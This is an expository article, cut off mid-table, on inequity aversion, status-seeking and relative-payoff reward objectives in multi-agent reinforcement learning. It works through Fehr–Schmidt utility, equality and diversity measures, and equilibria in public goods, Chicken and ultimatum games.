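# Inequity aversion and relative-payoff objectives in multi-agent training: uniform or stratified populations?

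## What the question means: three objectives and three kinds of uniformity

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several artificial agents share an environment, and each learns by trial and error how to act in it. In the simplest case, an agent learns only from its own payoff. A relative-payoff objective makes its reward depend on the other agents' payoffs as well. The best-known example is inequity aversion, in which an agent loses utility whenever its payoff is higher or lower than the others'. Other relative-payoff objectives reward an agent for the size of its lead or for its rank. Most of these formulas come from economics, where they describe people who mind unfairness or seek status. Machine-learning researchers borrowed inequity aversion to get self-interested agents to cooperate.

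The effect of such objectives on a whole population is harder to determine than their effect on one agent. The members may converge until they are interchangeable, or they may settle into lasting subgroups, such as workers and free riders (agents that take from a shared good and contribute nothing to it). "Interchangeable" can refer to the agents' earnings, their behavior, or the objectives they learn from. A population can easily be uniform in one of these respects and split in another.

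### Agents, policies and social dilemmas

At each step an agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on its observations. Training adjusts the policy so that actions with good consequences become more likely. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) describes the usual setting with many agents. Each agent has its own policy and reward, there is no team reward, and what happens next depends on all the agents' actions. Each agent maximises the expected sum of its own rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

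Problems arise in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. A standard test case is Cleanup, which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) used with groups of five in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks in a field. Waste builds up in the water supply and slows the growth of apples, stopping it entirely above a certain level. An agent can leave the field to clean up the waste, but cleaning earns nothing. An agent therefore earns more reward by picking apples while others clean, but if nobody cleans, the apples stop growing. Learners that received only their own apple rewards did not solve this problem.

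One remedy is an intrinsic reward, a term that the researcher adds to the environment's reward during training to express a preference. The apples are then the extrinsic reward, and the agent learns from the sum of the two. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) connects this to an older distinction in social psychology between a game's "given" payoffs and its "effective" payoffs, which are the same outcomes as a particular player values them. Two players can face the same given payoffs but have opposite best moves if one values the other player's gain and the other values the gap between them. Here, "payoff" always means the given kind, so inequality in a population means inequality in apples, not counting the intrinsic reward.

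### The Fehr–Schmidt utility function

In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed the formula that most later work on inequity aversion starts from. For *n* players with payoffs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the utility of player *i* is

$$U_i = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0)$$

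The first term is the player's own payoff. The second is the total amount by which higher earners exceed that payoff, divided by the number of other players and multiplied by α, the envy parameter. The third is the total amount by which lower earners fall short of it, divided by the same number and multiplied by β, the guilt parameter. "Envy" and "guilt" are only names for these weights.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that the weight β is no larger than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead by the same amount. They also assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. At β = 1, a player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. In a two-player game, a player who is behind will give up one dollar if doing so takes at least (1 + α)/α dollars from the other, which is $1.25 when α =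 4. The lower limit on β is there for convenience. Fehr and Schmidt say that people with a negative β exist, but leave them out because they have virtually no effect on equilibrium behaviour in the games analysed.

If three agents have payoffs of 10, 6 and 2, and all have α = 1 and β = 0.5, their utilities are 7, 3 and −4. The first agent is ahead of the others by 4 and 8, an average of 6, and loses half of that, or 3. The second loses 2 for being behind the first and 1 for being ahead of the third. The third is behind the others by 8 and 4, and loses the full average of 6.

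Fehr and Schmidt call the comparison self-centred because only the gaps between a player's own payoff and the others' payoffs reduce its utility. The leader's utility would therefore still be 7 if the two trailing agents had earned 4 each instead of 6 and 2.

Dividing by *n* − 1 keeps the weight of the comparison steady as groups grow, but it also raises the β a leader needs before it will give money to a single member. In a two-player game, a leader who hands over one dollar closes the gap by two, so it is indifferent at β = 0.5. In a larger group, a dollar given to one member closes that gap by two and each of the others by only one. The point of indifference rises to (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is two thirds for three players and 0.9 for ten. The leader in the example would therefore not hand a unit to the poorest agent, but it would give up some of its payoff for something that raised everyone's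 payoff at once, such as cleaning a river.

The formula also doesn't specify who counts as "everyone". Fehr and Schmidt take the comparison group to be all the players in the experiment, and call the right choice an empirical question. They cite interviews in which workers at non-unionised firms compared themselves only with colleagues in the same firm. For artificial agents, the researcher chooses the comparison group, and that choice can determine the answer to the question about subgroups in advance. Suppose four agents earn 10, 10, 2 and 2, and each compares itself only with the agent that earns the same. The inequity term is then zero for every agent, so it creates no incentive to close the gap between the two pairs.

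### Difference and rank objectives, and the sign of β

A difference objective is an agent's own payoff minus the average payoff of the others. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) treats the two-player form, in which each player's score is its payoff minus the opponent's. It traces the link between such games and evolution in small populations to work by Schaffer in the late 1980s. A rank objective depends only on the order of the players' scores, not on the margins between them. In *Ranking Games that have Competitiveness-based Strategies* (2013), the player in place *k* receives the *k*-th prize. A lower place never earns a larger prize, and first place earns more than last.

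| Payoff | Fehr–Schmidt utility (α = 1, β = 0.5) | Difference objective | Rank objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 1st |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 2nd |
| 2 | −4 | −6 | 3rd |

The three objectives differ, even though all three columns put the agents in the same order. The agent in the middle row earned 6, which is exactly the average of the other two, so its difference score is 0, as it would be if all three had earned 6. The Fehr–Schmidt formula compares it with each neighbour separately and penalises it for both gaps. The difference scores also always add up to zero, so doubling everyone's apples cannot raise their total. Ranks contain even less information about the payoffs, since 6.1, 6 and 5.9 would produce the same last column.

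The objectives differ more when the leader has a choice to make. Suppose it can give up 1 to raise each of the others by 2, which turns payoffs of 10, 6 and 2 into 9, 8 and 4. Its Fehr–Schmidt utility rises from 7 to 7.5 and its difference score falls from 6 to 3, so it accepts under the first objective and refuses under the second. If it can instead give up 1 to lower each of the others by 2, the payoffs become 9, 4 and 0. Its Fehr–Schmidt utility falls to 5.5 and its difference score rises to 7, so both decisions reverse. A purely selfish agent refuses both offers, and an agent that cares only about rank is indifferent to both because it stays first either way.

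The sign of β accounts for the reversal. If a leader gives up 1 unit of payoff to change everyone else's payoff by *k*, and still leads afterwards, its Fehr–Schmidt utility changes by −1 + β(1 + *k*). With β = 0.5 the leader gains utility when *k* is above 1, so it will help the others. With β = −0.5 it gains only when *k* is below −3, so it will harm them. The size of β determines how large the effect on others must be. With α = 1 and β = −1, the formula gives the agent's own payoff plus its difference score, so a status seeker of this kind is a Fehr–Schmidt agent with the sign of β changed.

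Economists who tried to fit several theories into one equation arrived at the same dividing line. In 2002 Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, wrote a player's utility as a weighted sum of its own payoff and the other player's, with one weight on the other's payoff for when the player is ahead and another for when it is behind. Competitive preferences, which they link to the psychology of status, have a negative weight in both positions. Aversion to differences has a negative weight when behind and a positive one when ahead. The review by Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, uses the same scheme and adds altruists, whose weights are positive in both positions, and selfish players, whose weights are zero. (Their α is the weight on the other player's payoff, so its sign is the reverse of the envy parameter's.)

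An inequity-averse agent and a status seeker behave the same way when they are behind. Both will give up some of their own payoff to reduce the payoff of whoever is ahead. They differ only when they are ahead themselves, when the inequity-averse agent will sacrifice payoff to shrink its advantage and the status seeker will do so to widen it. Knowing that agents care about relative payoff is therefore not enough to predict how a population will behave. One also needs to know β and how often agents are ahead.

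### Payoffs, behaviour and objectives

A population is homogenised in payoffs if its members earn about the same. It is stratified by payoffs if the same agents stay in a higher or a lower class from one episode of the game to the next. A population can therefore be unequal in every episode without being stratified. In Escape Room, one of the games that Mohamed and colleagues use, some agents must take a penalty for pulling a lever so that others can leave, and every episode has losers. When they gave each agent a running record of everyone's estimated past returns, the penalised role moved around the group instead of always falling on the same agents, and there was no longer a lasting underclass.

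A population is homogenised in behaviour when its agents choose similar actions in similar situations. A population stratified by behaviour has separated into groups with distinct policies, such as cleaners and pickers. The common form of this stratification is role specialisation, where agents settle into different tasks, and it need not involve unequal payoffs.

Objectives are uniform when every agent has the same α and β, or the same rank reward, and stratified when the population contains distinct types, such as agents with a positive β and agents with a negative one. In most training runs the researcher sets the objectives beforehand and they never change, so any uniformity is part of the experiment's design. Uniformity can be a finding only when a process such as selection acts on the objectives themselves.

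Two small cases show that these kinds of uniformity are independent. If two agents carry a load through a door, one lifting and the other steering, and each receives 5 for delivery, they have identical payoffs but different roles. In the second case, two selfish agents play Chicken. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 4 and its partner gets 1. An agent does better by defecting against a cooperator (4 beats 3) and by cooperating against a defector (1 beats 0). As Hughes and colleagues point out, the stable outcomes in pure strategies are therefore the two in which exactly one agent defects. The agents have the same objective and are interchangeable, yet the defector gets four times as much as the cooperator.

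Trained agents do this too. McKee and colleagues gave all thirty members of each population the same fully altruistic objective and had them harvest apples from patches that never recover once empty. These populations ended with an average equality score of 0.29, where 1 means all agents earn the same, compared with 0.90 for populations of selfish agents. McKee and colleagues suggest that somebody still has to take the apples even if everyone prefers others to have them, and that a small minority ended up specialising in taking them.

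### Measuring each kind

For payoffs the usual measure is the equality score, one minus the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes. Hughes and colleagues compute it from the agents' total rewards $R_i$ over an episode:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

For 10, 6 and 2 this gives about 0.70. Three properties of the score matter when comparing studies. If one agent takes everything, the score is 1/*N*, so the minimum for five agents is 0.2, not zero. The score breaks down when total reward is near zero or negative, which happens in Cleanup when nobody cleans. It also measures relative gaps, while the Fehr–Schmidt penalties depend on absolute ones. Adding 100 to every payoff in the example raises equality to 0.98 but leaves each agent's envy and guilt losses unchanged.

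A more serious limit for this question is that the score does not detect classes. Four agents who earn 5, 5, 15 and 15 form two strata, and four who earn 4, 8, 12 and 16 form an even ladder, but both groups score 0.75. In *Beyond Scalar Welfare* (AAMAS 2026), Nguyen, Pham and colleagues criticize the Gini coefficient for hiding who is above or below the mean and how the excess clusters. Their replacement measures how far each agent's payoff falls outside a tolerance band around the mean, then calculates how much of that excess would have to move for all agents to carry an equal share. This is useful for spotting one agent that carries the whole burden, but it can fail completely to detect two classes. With a tolerance of a quarter of the mean, all four agents in the split group lie 2.5 outside the band, so the excess is already even and the group gets a perfect score of zero. The ladder gets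 a worse score. Nguyen and colleagues suggest splitting the measure into a part above the mean and a part below, which would repair this case, but a simpler remedy is to look at each agent's payoff over many episodes.

A natural way to measure uniformity of behaviour is to give two policies the same observation and compare what they would do. In *System Neural Diversity*, Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023) collect observations from actual play, feed each one to both policies, and compute the Wasserstein distance between the resulting action distributions, which is roughly how far probability would have to move to turn one into the other. Averaging over observations gives the distance between two agents, and averaging over all pairs gives a single figure for the population, where zero means identical policies. Wasserstein distance suits continuous actions such as velocities. Where agents choose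 from a short list of moves, an alternative is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of action probabilities. Both versions require the agents to share the same observations and actions, as does *Graph-SND* (2026), a recent extension of the measure.

In one of Bettini and colleagues' tests, four agents each had to reach a goal. The agents earned the same reward whether they had four separate goals or all shared one, so reward alone would not have revealed the difference. The diversity figure, however, fell towards zero as more of them shared a goal.

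But the population figure is an average, so like the Gini coefficient it can take the same value for populations with different structures. Four agents split evenly into two blocs at distance 1 from each other average two thirds, and so do four agents who are all two thirds apart. Adding copies of existing agents can also lower the average. When Bettini and colleagues kept two goals and raised the number of agents from two to eight, the figure dropped from 1.49 to 0.81, although there were still two blocs. Finding strata requires looking for clusters in the table of pairwise distances.

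Agents with identical policies can also behave differently. In another of their tasks, two robots joined by a rod with an off-centre load had to pass through a gap. A single shared policy succeeded because each robot could infer its role from its observations. The distance between their policies was zero by construction, so a study of roles needs to measure directly what each agent did, such as how much waste it removed.

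Objectives are the easiest to measure when the researcher has set them, because the researcher can read the spread of α and β across agents from the code. McKee and colleagues instead use a single number, the social value orientation, which is an angle representing the split between own and others' reward that an agent aims for. An angle of 0° is selfish, 45° is equal and 90° is altruistic. They describe a population by the mean and standard deviation of its members' angles, and a standard deviation of zero means uniform objectives.

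Fehr and Charness object that psychologists' tests of this orientation cannot identify inequity aversion, because the tests do not separate how people value others' payoffs when ahead from how they value them when behind. The objection applies unevenly to artificial agents because two different formulas share the same name. Mohamed and colleagues use the angle to set fixed weights on own and others' outcomes, so an agent at 45° gains reward when others' outcomes improve, even if it is already behind them. McKee and colleagues treat the angle as a target and penalise any departure from it, so their 45° agent loses reward when ahead or behind. But it compares itself only with the average, so in the group that earned 10, 6 and 2, the agent with 6 would be exactly on target.

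## What the Fehr–Schmidt model predicts for groups

### Chicken: from opposite roles to matching ones

In the game of Chicken from the previous section, selfish players settle into opposite roles. One stands firm (defects) and earns 4, while the other yields (cooperates) and earns 1.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player yields half the time and earns 2 on average. In *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, a laboratory experiment with a game of this type, play settled close to the mixed equilibrium when opponents came from a single population, but moved towards a pure outcome with very unequal payoffs when they came from two separate populations. It seems to help players coordinate if something marks who should take which role, even something as arbitrary as which population they belong to.

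Inequity aversion changes the game because both unequal outcomes contain a gap of 3. A player's utilities become:

| | Other yields | Other stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 3 | 1 − 3α |
| **Stand firm** | 4 − 3β | 0 |

Against a yielder, the player now prefers to yield if 4 − 3β < 3, or β > 1/3. Against someone who stands firm, it prefers to stand firm too if 1 − 3α < 0, or α > 1/3. When both players are above both thresholds, each wants to copy the other, so the unequal outcomes are no longer equilibria. Two uniform equilibria replace them, one where both players yield and earn 3 each, and one where both stand firm and earn nothing.

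Envy without enough guilt does worse than selfishness here. If α is above 1/3 and β below it, which the model allows, standing firm is the best reply to either move. Both players then earn 0, whereas two selfish players in opposite roles would have earned 5 between them. Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram (2008), in *Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game*, sort players in the same way for a version with different payoffs, where both thresholds are 0.5. (Only 5% of their participants copied the other player's move, and 53% played selfishly.)

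Even a player above both thresholds will yield only if it thinks the other is likely to yield too. Setting the two rows of the table equal gives the probability it needs, (3α − 1)/(3α + 3β − 2). With β = 0.6, this is 50% for α = 0.6, 71% for α = 1 and 93% for α = 4. The good equilibrium still exists when players are more envious, but it is harder to reach.

*The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2006) works through the same change in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. Selfish players both defect. If both have β above 1/3, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one.

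Fehr and Schmidt also pair an inequity-averse player with a selfish one, each knowing the other's type. If they move at the same time, the selfish player defects, and the other expects this and defects too. If the selfish player moves first, it cooperates because it knows that its partner will match whatever it does. The mix of objectives is the same in both cases, and the two players behave alike in each, but the order of moves determines whether they cooperate or defect.

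### Contributors and free riders

For larger groups, the central results come from the public goods game in the 1999 paper by Fehr and Schmidt. Each of *n* players has an endowment *y* and puts some amount $g_i$ of it into a common pot. Every unit in the pot pays *m* to every player, including those who gave nothing:

$$x_i = y - g_i + m\sum_{j} g_j, \qquad \frac{1}{n} < m < 1$$

A player who contributes one unit loses 1 − *m*, since *m* is below 1, but the group as a whole gains because *m* is above 1/*n*. Selfish players therefore contribute nothing, although all of them would be better off if everyone contributed everything.

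Proposition 4 in the paper shows that an inequity-averse player gives nothing, whatever the others do, if *m* + β is below 1. Contributing one unit lowers a player's payoff by one unit relative to every other player, because all players receive the same return *m*. The contribution reduces the player's own payoff by 1 − *m* and its guilt by at most β, which happens when it is ahead of everyone. If *m* + β is below 1, the reduction in guilt is always smaller than the loss in payoff.

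Players with *m* + β above 1 are conditional contributors. Suppose that *k* players never give and that all the others give the same amount. A contributor who cuts its gift by one unit saves 1 − *m* in money. It also closes part of its gap with the *k* free riders, which is worth αk/(*n* − 1), but it moves ahead of the other contributors and loses β(*n* − *k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) in guilt. Rearranged, the condition for it to keep giving is

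$$\frac{k}{n-1} < \frac{m+\beta-1}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If this holds for every conditional contributor, there are equilibria in which the *k* free riders give nothing and the conditional contributors all give the same amount, which can be anything from zero to the whole endowment. The right-hand side is at most *m*/2 when β is at most α. So if *k*/(*n* − 1) is greater than *m*/2, nobody contributes in any equilibrium, however strongly the conditional contributors dislike being ahead.

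Take ten players with an endowment of 10 each and *m* = 0.75, and give the conditional contributors β = 0.6. The number of free riders they will tolerate depends on their envy:

| α of the contributors | Limit on *k* from the formula | Free riders tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.97 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 |

With two free riders and α = 0.6, the other eight players can contribute everything they have. The pot then holds 80 and pays 60 to each player. Contributors earn 60, while free riders earn 70 because they also keep their endowments. The population is stratified by behaviour, with a modest difference in payoffs (the equality score is 0.97).

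Raising α to 1 is just enough to eliminate the equilibrium in which eight players contribute. For each unit a contributor withholds, it now gains 0.472 from extra money and reduced envy and loses 0.467 from guilt. All eight contributors have the same incentive, so the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which nobody gives and everyone earns 10. Payoffs are then equal, but the former contributors have lost five sixths of their income.

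The two classes in this example exist only because the players have different objectives. If all ten had the same α and β, they would all give the same amount in any equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose some gave more than others. The lowest giver is ahead of more players than the highest giver would be if it cut its gift slightly. Giving more would therefore relieve more guilt for the lowest giver and put it behind fewer players. If the highest giver does better by keeping its gift than by cutting it, the lowest giver must do better by giving more, so unequal giving cannot be an equilibrium. In Chicken, by contrast, players with identical objectives take opposite roles if their aversion is weak.

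The coexistence of contributors and free riders also depends on the shape of the penalty. The Fehr–Schmidt formula penalizes the first unit of advantage over a fellow contributor at the same rate as every later unit. Fehr and Schmidt compare this with a rival model by the economists Bolton and Ockenfels, in which a very small departure from equality carries almost no penalty. A contributor can then start to cut its gift with almost no loss from inequality, so giving nothing is the only equilibrium for any *m* below 1. A researcher who squared the payoff gaps in an agent's reward, perhaps to make training smoother, would get the same result.

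### One envious enforcer

Envy undermines cooperation in the game above because the only way to catch up with a free rider is to stop contributing. Fehr and Schmidt then add a second stage in which players see all contributions and can punish each other. Taking one unit from another player costs the punisher *c*, which lies between 0 and 1. Selfish players never punish, so the second stage changes nothing for them.

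Proposition 5 supposes that *n′* of the players are "conditionally cooperative enforcers" and that the rest are entirely selfish. An enforcer must have *m* + β of at least 1, so that it is willing to contribute when the others do, and enough envy to satisfy

$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(n-1)(1+\alpha) - (n'-1)(\alpha+\beta)}$$

There is then an equilibrium in which all *n* players contribute their full endowments. If one selfish player gives less, the enforcers punish it until its payoff equals theirs. This leaves it with less than it would have earned by contributing in full, so it contributes in full.

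A single enforcer can be enough to deter free riding. In the ten-player game, a player with α = 4 and β = 0.6 can be that enforcer if *c* is below 0.089. Suppose *c* is 0.08 and one selfish player keeps its 10 while the others contribute everything. Before punishment, the free rider has 77.5 and everyone else has 67.5. The enforcer takes 10.87 from the free rider at a cost of 0.87, which leaves both with 66.6. The free rider would have earned 75 by contributing.

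The threat is credible because the enforcer prefers to carry it out. Each unit of punishment costs it 0.08 in money and puts it further behind the eight bystanders, but it also closes the gap with the free rider by 0.92, which at α = 4 slightly outweighs both losses. So the same envy that makes the enforcer unwilling to tolerate even one free rider in the game without punishment now leads nine selfish players to contribute everything.

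As long as the threat works, nobody has to punish. All ten players give 10 and earn 75, so the population is uniform in behaviour and payoffs, even though one player has a different objective from the other nine. An observer can't tell from the equilibrium actions which player is the enforcer.

Enforcing cooperation gets harder as groups grow. A lone enforcer can do it only if the punishment cost *c* is below 1/(*n* − 1), however high the enforcer's α. That limit is a third for four players and about 0.01 for a hundred. Fehr and Schmidt point out that a larger group is also more likely to include someone with a very high α, and guess that moderate changes in size make little difference. Given the limit on *c*, a much larger group would probably need several enforcers or a very low *c*.

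Status seekers can also use a punishment stage to extend their lead over others. Fehr and Schmidt calculate that, with four players and a price of 0.2, a free rider would punish contributors for this reason only if its β were below −0.75, which they consider implausible. Their calculation leaves out that paying for the punishment also shrinks the free rider's lead over the players it does not punish. Including this moves the limit to −1.5. But the limit depends heavily on the price, and at 0.1 it is only −0.43. At that price, an agent with β = −1, the status seeker whose utility is its own payoff plus its difference score, would pay to punish the others even in a group where everyone contributes, which would break the cooperative equilibrium. Such preferences may be rare among people, but a researcher can give an artificial agent any β.

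Full contribution is also only one of a continuum of equilibria in this game, which again includes zero contribution by everyone. Fehr and Schmidt argue that players will settle on full contribution because it is the only outcome that is both efficient and the same for everyone, which makes it a natural focal point. This argument is plausible for people who can reason about the game as a whole, but weaker for agents that learn by trial and error and may start out with hardly anyone contributing. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their model cannot explain how play changes over time. It identifies the states in which a population could settle, but doesn't show that learning would lead to any of them.

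### Why competition cancels inequity aversion

In an ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a fixed sum. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A responder who dislikes being behind rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α), which is a third for α = 1. Envy protects the responder, who is the weaker side, and can narrow the range of possible outcomes. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) shows that the set of symmetric equilibria in this game shrinks as envy and a separate moral concern grow stronger, because the lowest offer that players can sustain rises.

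That protection disappears when proposers compete. Suppose several proposers make offers to one responder, who can accept or reject only the highest. Fehr and Schmidt show in Proposition 2 that, whatever the players' α and β, the only equilibrium outcome is for at least two proposers to offer the entire sum and for the responder to accept it.

Suppose there are nine proposers, the sum is 100, and the best offer so far is 60. A losing proposer earns nothing and is behind both the responder, with 60, and the winner, with 40. If it offers 61 instead, it earns 39, its gap with the responder shrinks from 60 to 22, and it moves ahead of the other eight proposers. Even with α = 4 and β = 0.6, its utility rises from −44 to about 8. The same reasoning applies to every offer below 100. Even if all ten players are extremely averse to inequity, the responder ends up with everything and the proposers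 with nothing, an equality score of 0.1, which is the lowest possible for ten players.

The proposers cannot prevent this because none of them can create an equal outcome alone. If a proposer holds back, someone else wins and the inequality remains, so it may as well try to be on the better side of it. To show how this powerlessness matters, Fehr and Schmidt describe a variant in which the responder can choose any of the offers and the chosen proposer can then withdraw, which destroys the whole sum. An envious proposer would cancel a very lopsided deal. The responder may therefore prefer a safe offer of half to a higher one that might be withdrawn, and proposers have less reason to outbid each other.

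Competition among responders has a similar effect. If several responders can accept one proposer's offer, at least one of them has α = 0, and the proposer's own β is below (*n* − 1)/*n*, then in equilibrium the proposer offers nothing and a responder still accepts. The others gain nothing by refusing, since the unequal deal goes ahead without them. The outcome therefore depends on the least envious responder, whereas in the public goods game with punishment it can depend on the most envious player.

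### The 1999 distribution of types

To turn these propositions into predictions about people, Fehr and Schmidt needed to know how common each type was. They chose a simple distribution to fit earlier ultimatum experiments, inferring α from the offers responders rejected and β from the offers proposers made.

| Share of players | α | Lowest share accepted | β | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
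| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 4/9 |
| 30% | 1 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 10% | 4 | 4/9 | 0.6 | 1/2 |

The ultimatum data determine the shares for α and for β separately. Pairing them as in these rows also requires assuming that α and β are perfectly correlated. Fehr and Schmidt admit that this assumption is not fully realistic but make it to keep the calculation simple.

In a public goods game without punishment, with four players and *m* = 0.5, a single player who never gives stops all contributions, because that player makes up a third of the others' comparison group, which is more than *m*/2 = 0.25. Cooperation is possible only if all four players have β = 0.6, which has a probability of 0.4⁴, or 2.56%. When punishment is allowed, with *m* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.2, cooperation requires at least one player with α = 4 or at least two with α = 1, and the probability of such a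 group is 61.1%. Fehr and Schmidt compare these figures with laboratory results in which most people gave nothing without punishment and about 80% gave everything with it.

The first prediction is more robust than the second. An offer of half in the ultimatum game shows only that a proposer's β is at least 0.5, and any value above 0.5 would produce the same 2.56%. But when *m* is 0.4, an enforcer needs a β of at least 0.6, exactly the value that Fehr and Schmidt chose. A value of 0.59 would have fitted the ultimatum data just as well, but nobody would have qualified as an enforcer, and Proposition 5 would not have predicted cooperation in any group. The contrast between the two games is therefore better evidence for the general mechanism than for the figure of 61.1%.

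Fehr and Schmidt also predict that cooperation will be harder when the public good is worth more to some players than to others. If the difference is large enough, they expect cooperation to be impossible even with a high return or with punishment. Guilt deters a player from cutting its contribution when doing so would put it ahead of its equals, but in an asymmetric game a player who is already behind can catch up by giving less.

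For example, suppose two players each put in 10, and each unit in the pot pays 0.9 to the first and 0.6 to the second. They earn 18 and 12. If the second player gives one unit less, its own payoff rises by 0.4 and the first player's falls by 0.9, so the gap narrows from 6 to 4.7. The second player therefore has reasons of both self-interest and envy to give less. With α = 1 and β = 0.6 for both players, it benefits from giving less until its contribution falls to about 5.4. Each player then earns about 13.8, so they reach equality by giving up part of the joint gain. The prediction also matters for trained agents, since they often differ in position or ability.

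### Beliefs about the other players

These calculations mostly assume that players know what the others are like. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, studies a prisoner's dilemma in which each player knows only its own preferences and has to guess the other's. The main analysis is about altruism, and an appendix repeats it with Fehr–Schmidt utility. In the appendix's example, mutual cooperation pays 1 each and mutual defection 0, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 2. A player who thinks that the other will cooperate with probability *q* cooperates if

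$$q\beta - (1-q)\alpha \ge \frac{2-q}{4}$$

As *q* rises, guilt counts for more and envy for less, so players are more inclined to cooperate when they expect the other player to. In equilibrium, *q* must equal the share of players who cooperate. With α spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β between 0 and 3, Hashidate finds three such values: 0, 0.386 and 0.864. The middle one is unstable, so the same population, with the same payoffs and accurate beliefs, could settle at either no cooperation or 86% cooperation.

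However, the Fehr–Schmidt model and the definition in Hashidate's own appendix both require β to be below 1, and two thirds of the players in the example are above that limit. If β is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, with everything else unchanged, the condition has only one solution, at zero cooperation. Multiple equilibria can still arise in other cases. If everyone is known to have α = β = 0.6, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria of the same game, and a player needs to be about 76% sure that the other will cooperate before doing so itself. But a population with a realistic mix of types may have no cooperative equilibrium for optimism to select.

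Hashidate also considers players who do not fully trust their own estimate of the population. Such a player gives extra weight to the possibilities that would hurt it most, and shifts its estimate further the less confident it is. Under inequity aversion, it believes others are more envious and less prone to guilt than in its best estimate.

In the example, a type counts as favourable to cooperation if its β exceeds its α by at least 0.75. The player's best estimate is that 58% of others are favourable. This figure falls to 51% when the confidence parameter is 20, drops below half at about 18.4, and is 29% at 5. Hashidate treats 18.4 as the point where doubt alone undoes cooperation. But Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, which excludes every favourable type. For players who fit their original model, the share is zero at any level of confidence, so the threshold does not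 apply.

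## Economic models of status: when comparison leads to imitation, gambling or separate classes

Economists who study status often start by asking whether an agent that cares about its relative position will do more of something when everyone else does more of it. If so, comparison makes the population behave more alike, but if the agent does less, comparison can lead even identical agents to behave differently.

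### Curvature and imitation

Clark and Oswald (1998), in *Comparison-concave utility and following behaviour in social and economic settings*, describe an agent that chooses how much to do of some costly action, such as working or buying clothes. Its own level is $a$, the average level of the others is $a^*$, and its utility is

$$U = s\,v(a-a^*) + (1-s)\,u(a) - c(a)$$

Here *v* is the value of exceeding the average, *u* is the private benefit of the action, *c* is its cost, and *s* is the weight on status, between 0 and 1. More status is always better, so *v* is increasing. The formula includes no reward for resembling the other agents.

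At the agent's best choice, a little more of the action brings no further gain:

$$s\,v'(a-a^*) + (1-s)\,u'(a) - c'(a) = 0$$

This equation must continue to hold when the others change their behaviour. Differentiating it with respect to $a^*$, with $a$ free to adjust, gives the agent's response:

$$\frac{da}{da^*} = \frac{s\,v''}{s\,v'' + (1-s)\,u'' - c''}$$

The denominator is the second derivative of the agent's utility, which is negative at a maximum, so the response has the opposite sign to *v″*. If *v* is concave, the agent follows the others. If *v* is linear, it ignores them, and if *v* is convex, it does the opposite of what they do.

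When the others do more, the agent falls behind. If *v* is concave, a unit of status is worth more to an agent that has little of it, so the agent works to catch up. If *v* is convex, a unit of status is worth more to an agent that already has plenty, so an agent that falls behind puts its effort elsewhere. Suppose *s* = 0.5, the private benefit is linear and the cost has *c″* = 1. When the others raise their average by 3, the agent raises its own level by 1 if *v″* = −1 and lowers it by 3 if *v″* = 1.

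The same calculation gives the effect of comparison on differences within a group. Suppose the *n* members have different private benefits from the action, and their choices would differ by some gap if nobody cared about status. With *c″* = 1 and linear private benefits, comparison divides that gap by 1 − *s v″ n*/(*n* − 1). For five agents and the numbers above, linear comparison leaves the gap unchanged, concave comparison shrinks it to 62% of its original size, and convex comparison makes it 2.7 times as large.

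If *s v″* rises above (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.8 for five agents, even identical agents drift apart, because any small lead grows as each agent gradually adjusts its action to raise its utility. But an agent's choice is a maximum only if *s v″* stays below 1, and above 1 agents go to extremes. In large groups, therefore, only a narrow range of convex preferences splits the population in this way.

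Two variations on the model change the result. If the private benefit and the cost are both linear, an agent with concave *v* matches every change in the others' average one for one. Each agent then wants the same fixed lead over the average. If that lead is positive, they cannot all have it, and effort keeps rising until something outside the model stops it. If agents instead compare ratios, using *v*(*a*/*a*\*), concavity is not enough for imitation. Clark and Oswald show that marginal utility must fall more than proportionally as the ratio rises. A logarithm is on the boundary. Since log(*a*/*a*\*) equals log *a* minus log *a*\*, the others' average has no effect on the agent's best choice.

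### Curvature in the Fehr–Schmidt function

The Fehr–Schmidt function consists of straight segments that meet wherever the agent's payoff equals someone else's. An extra unit of payoff raises an agent's utility by 1 + α if it is behind everyone, because the unit also reduces its envy, and by 1 − β if it is ahead of everyone. The slope falls by (α + β)/(*n* − 1) each time the agent overtakes another, so the function is concave unless β is below −α.

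| Agent | α | β | Slope when behind all | Slope when ahead of all | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
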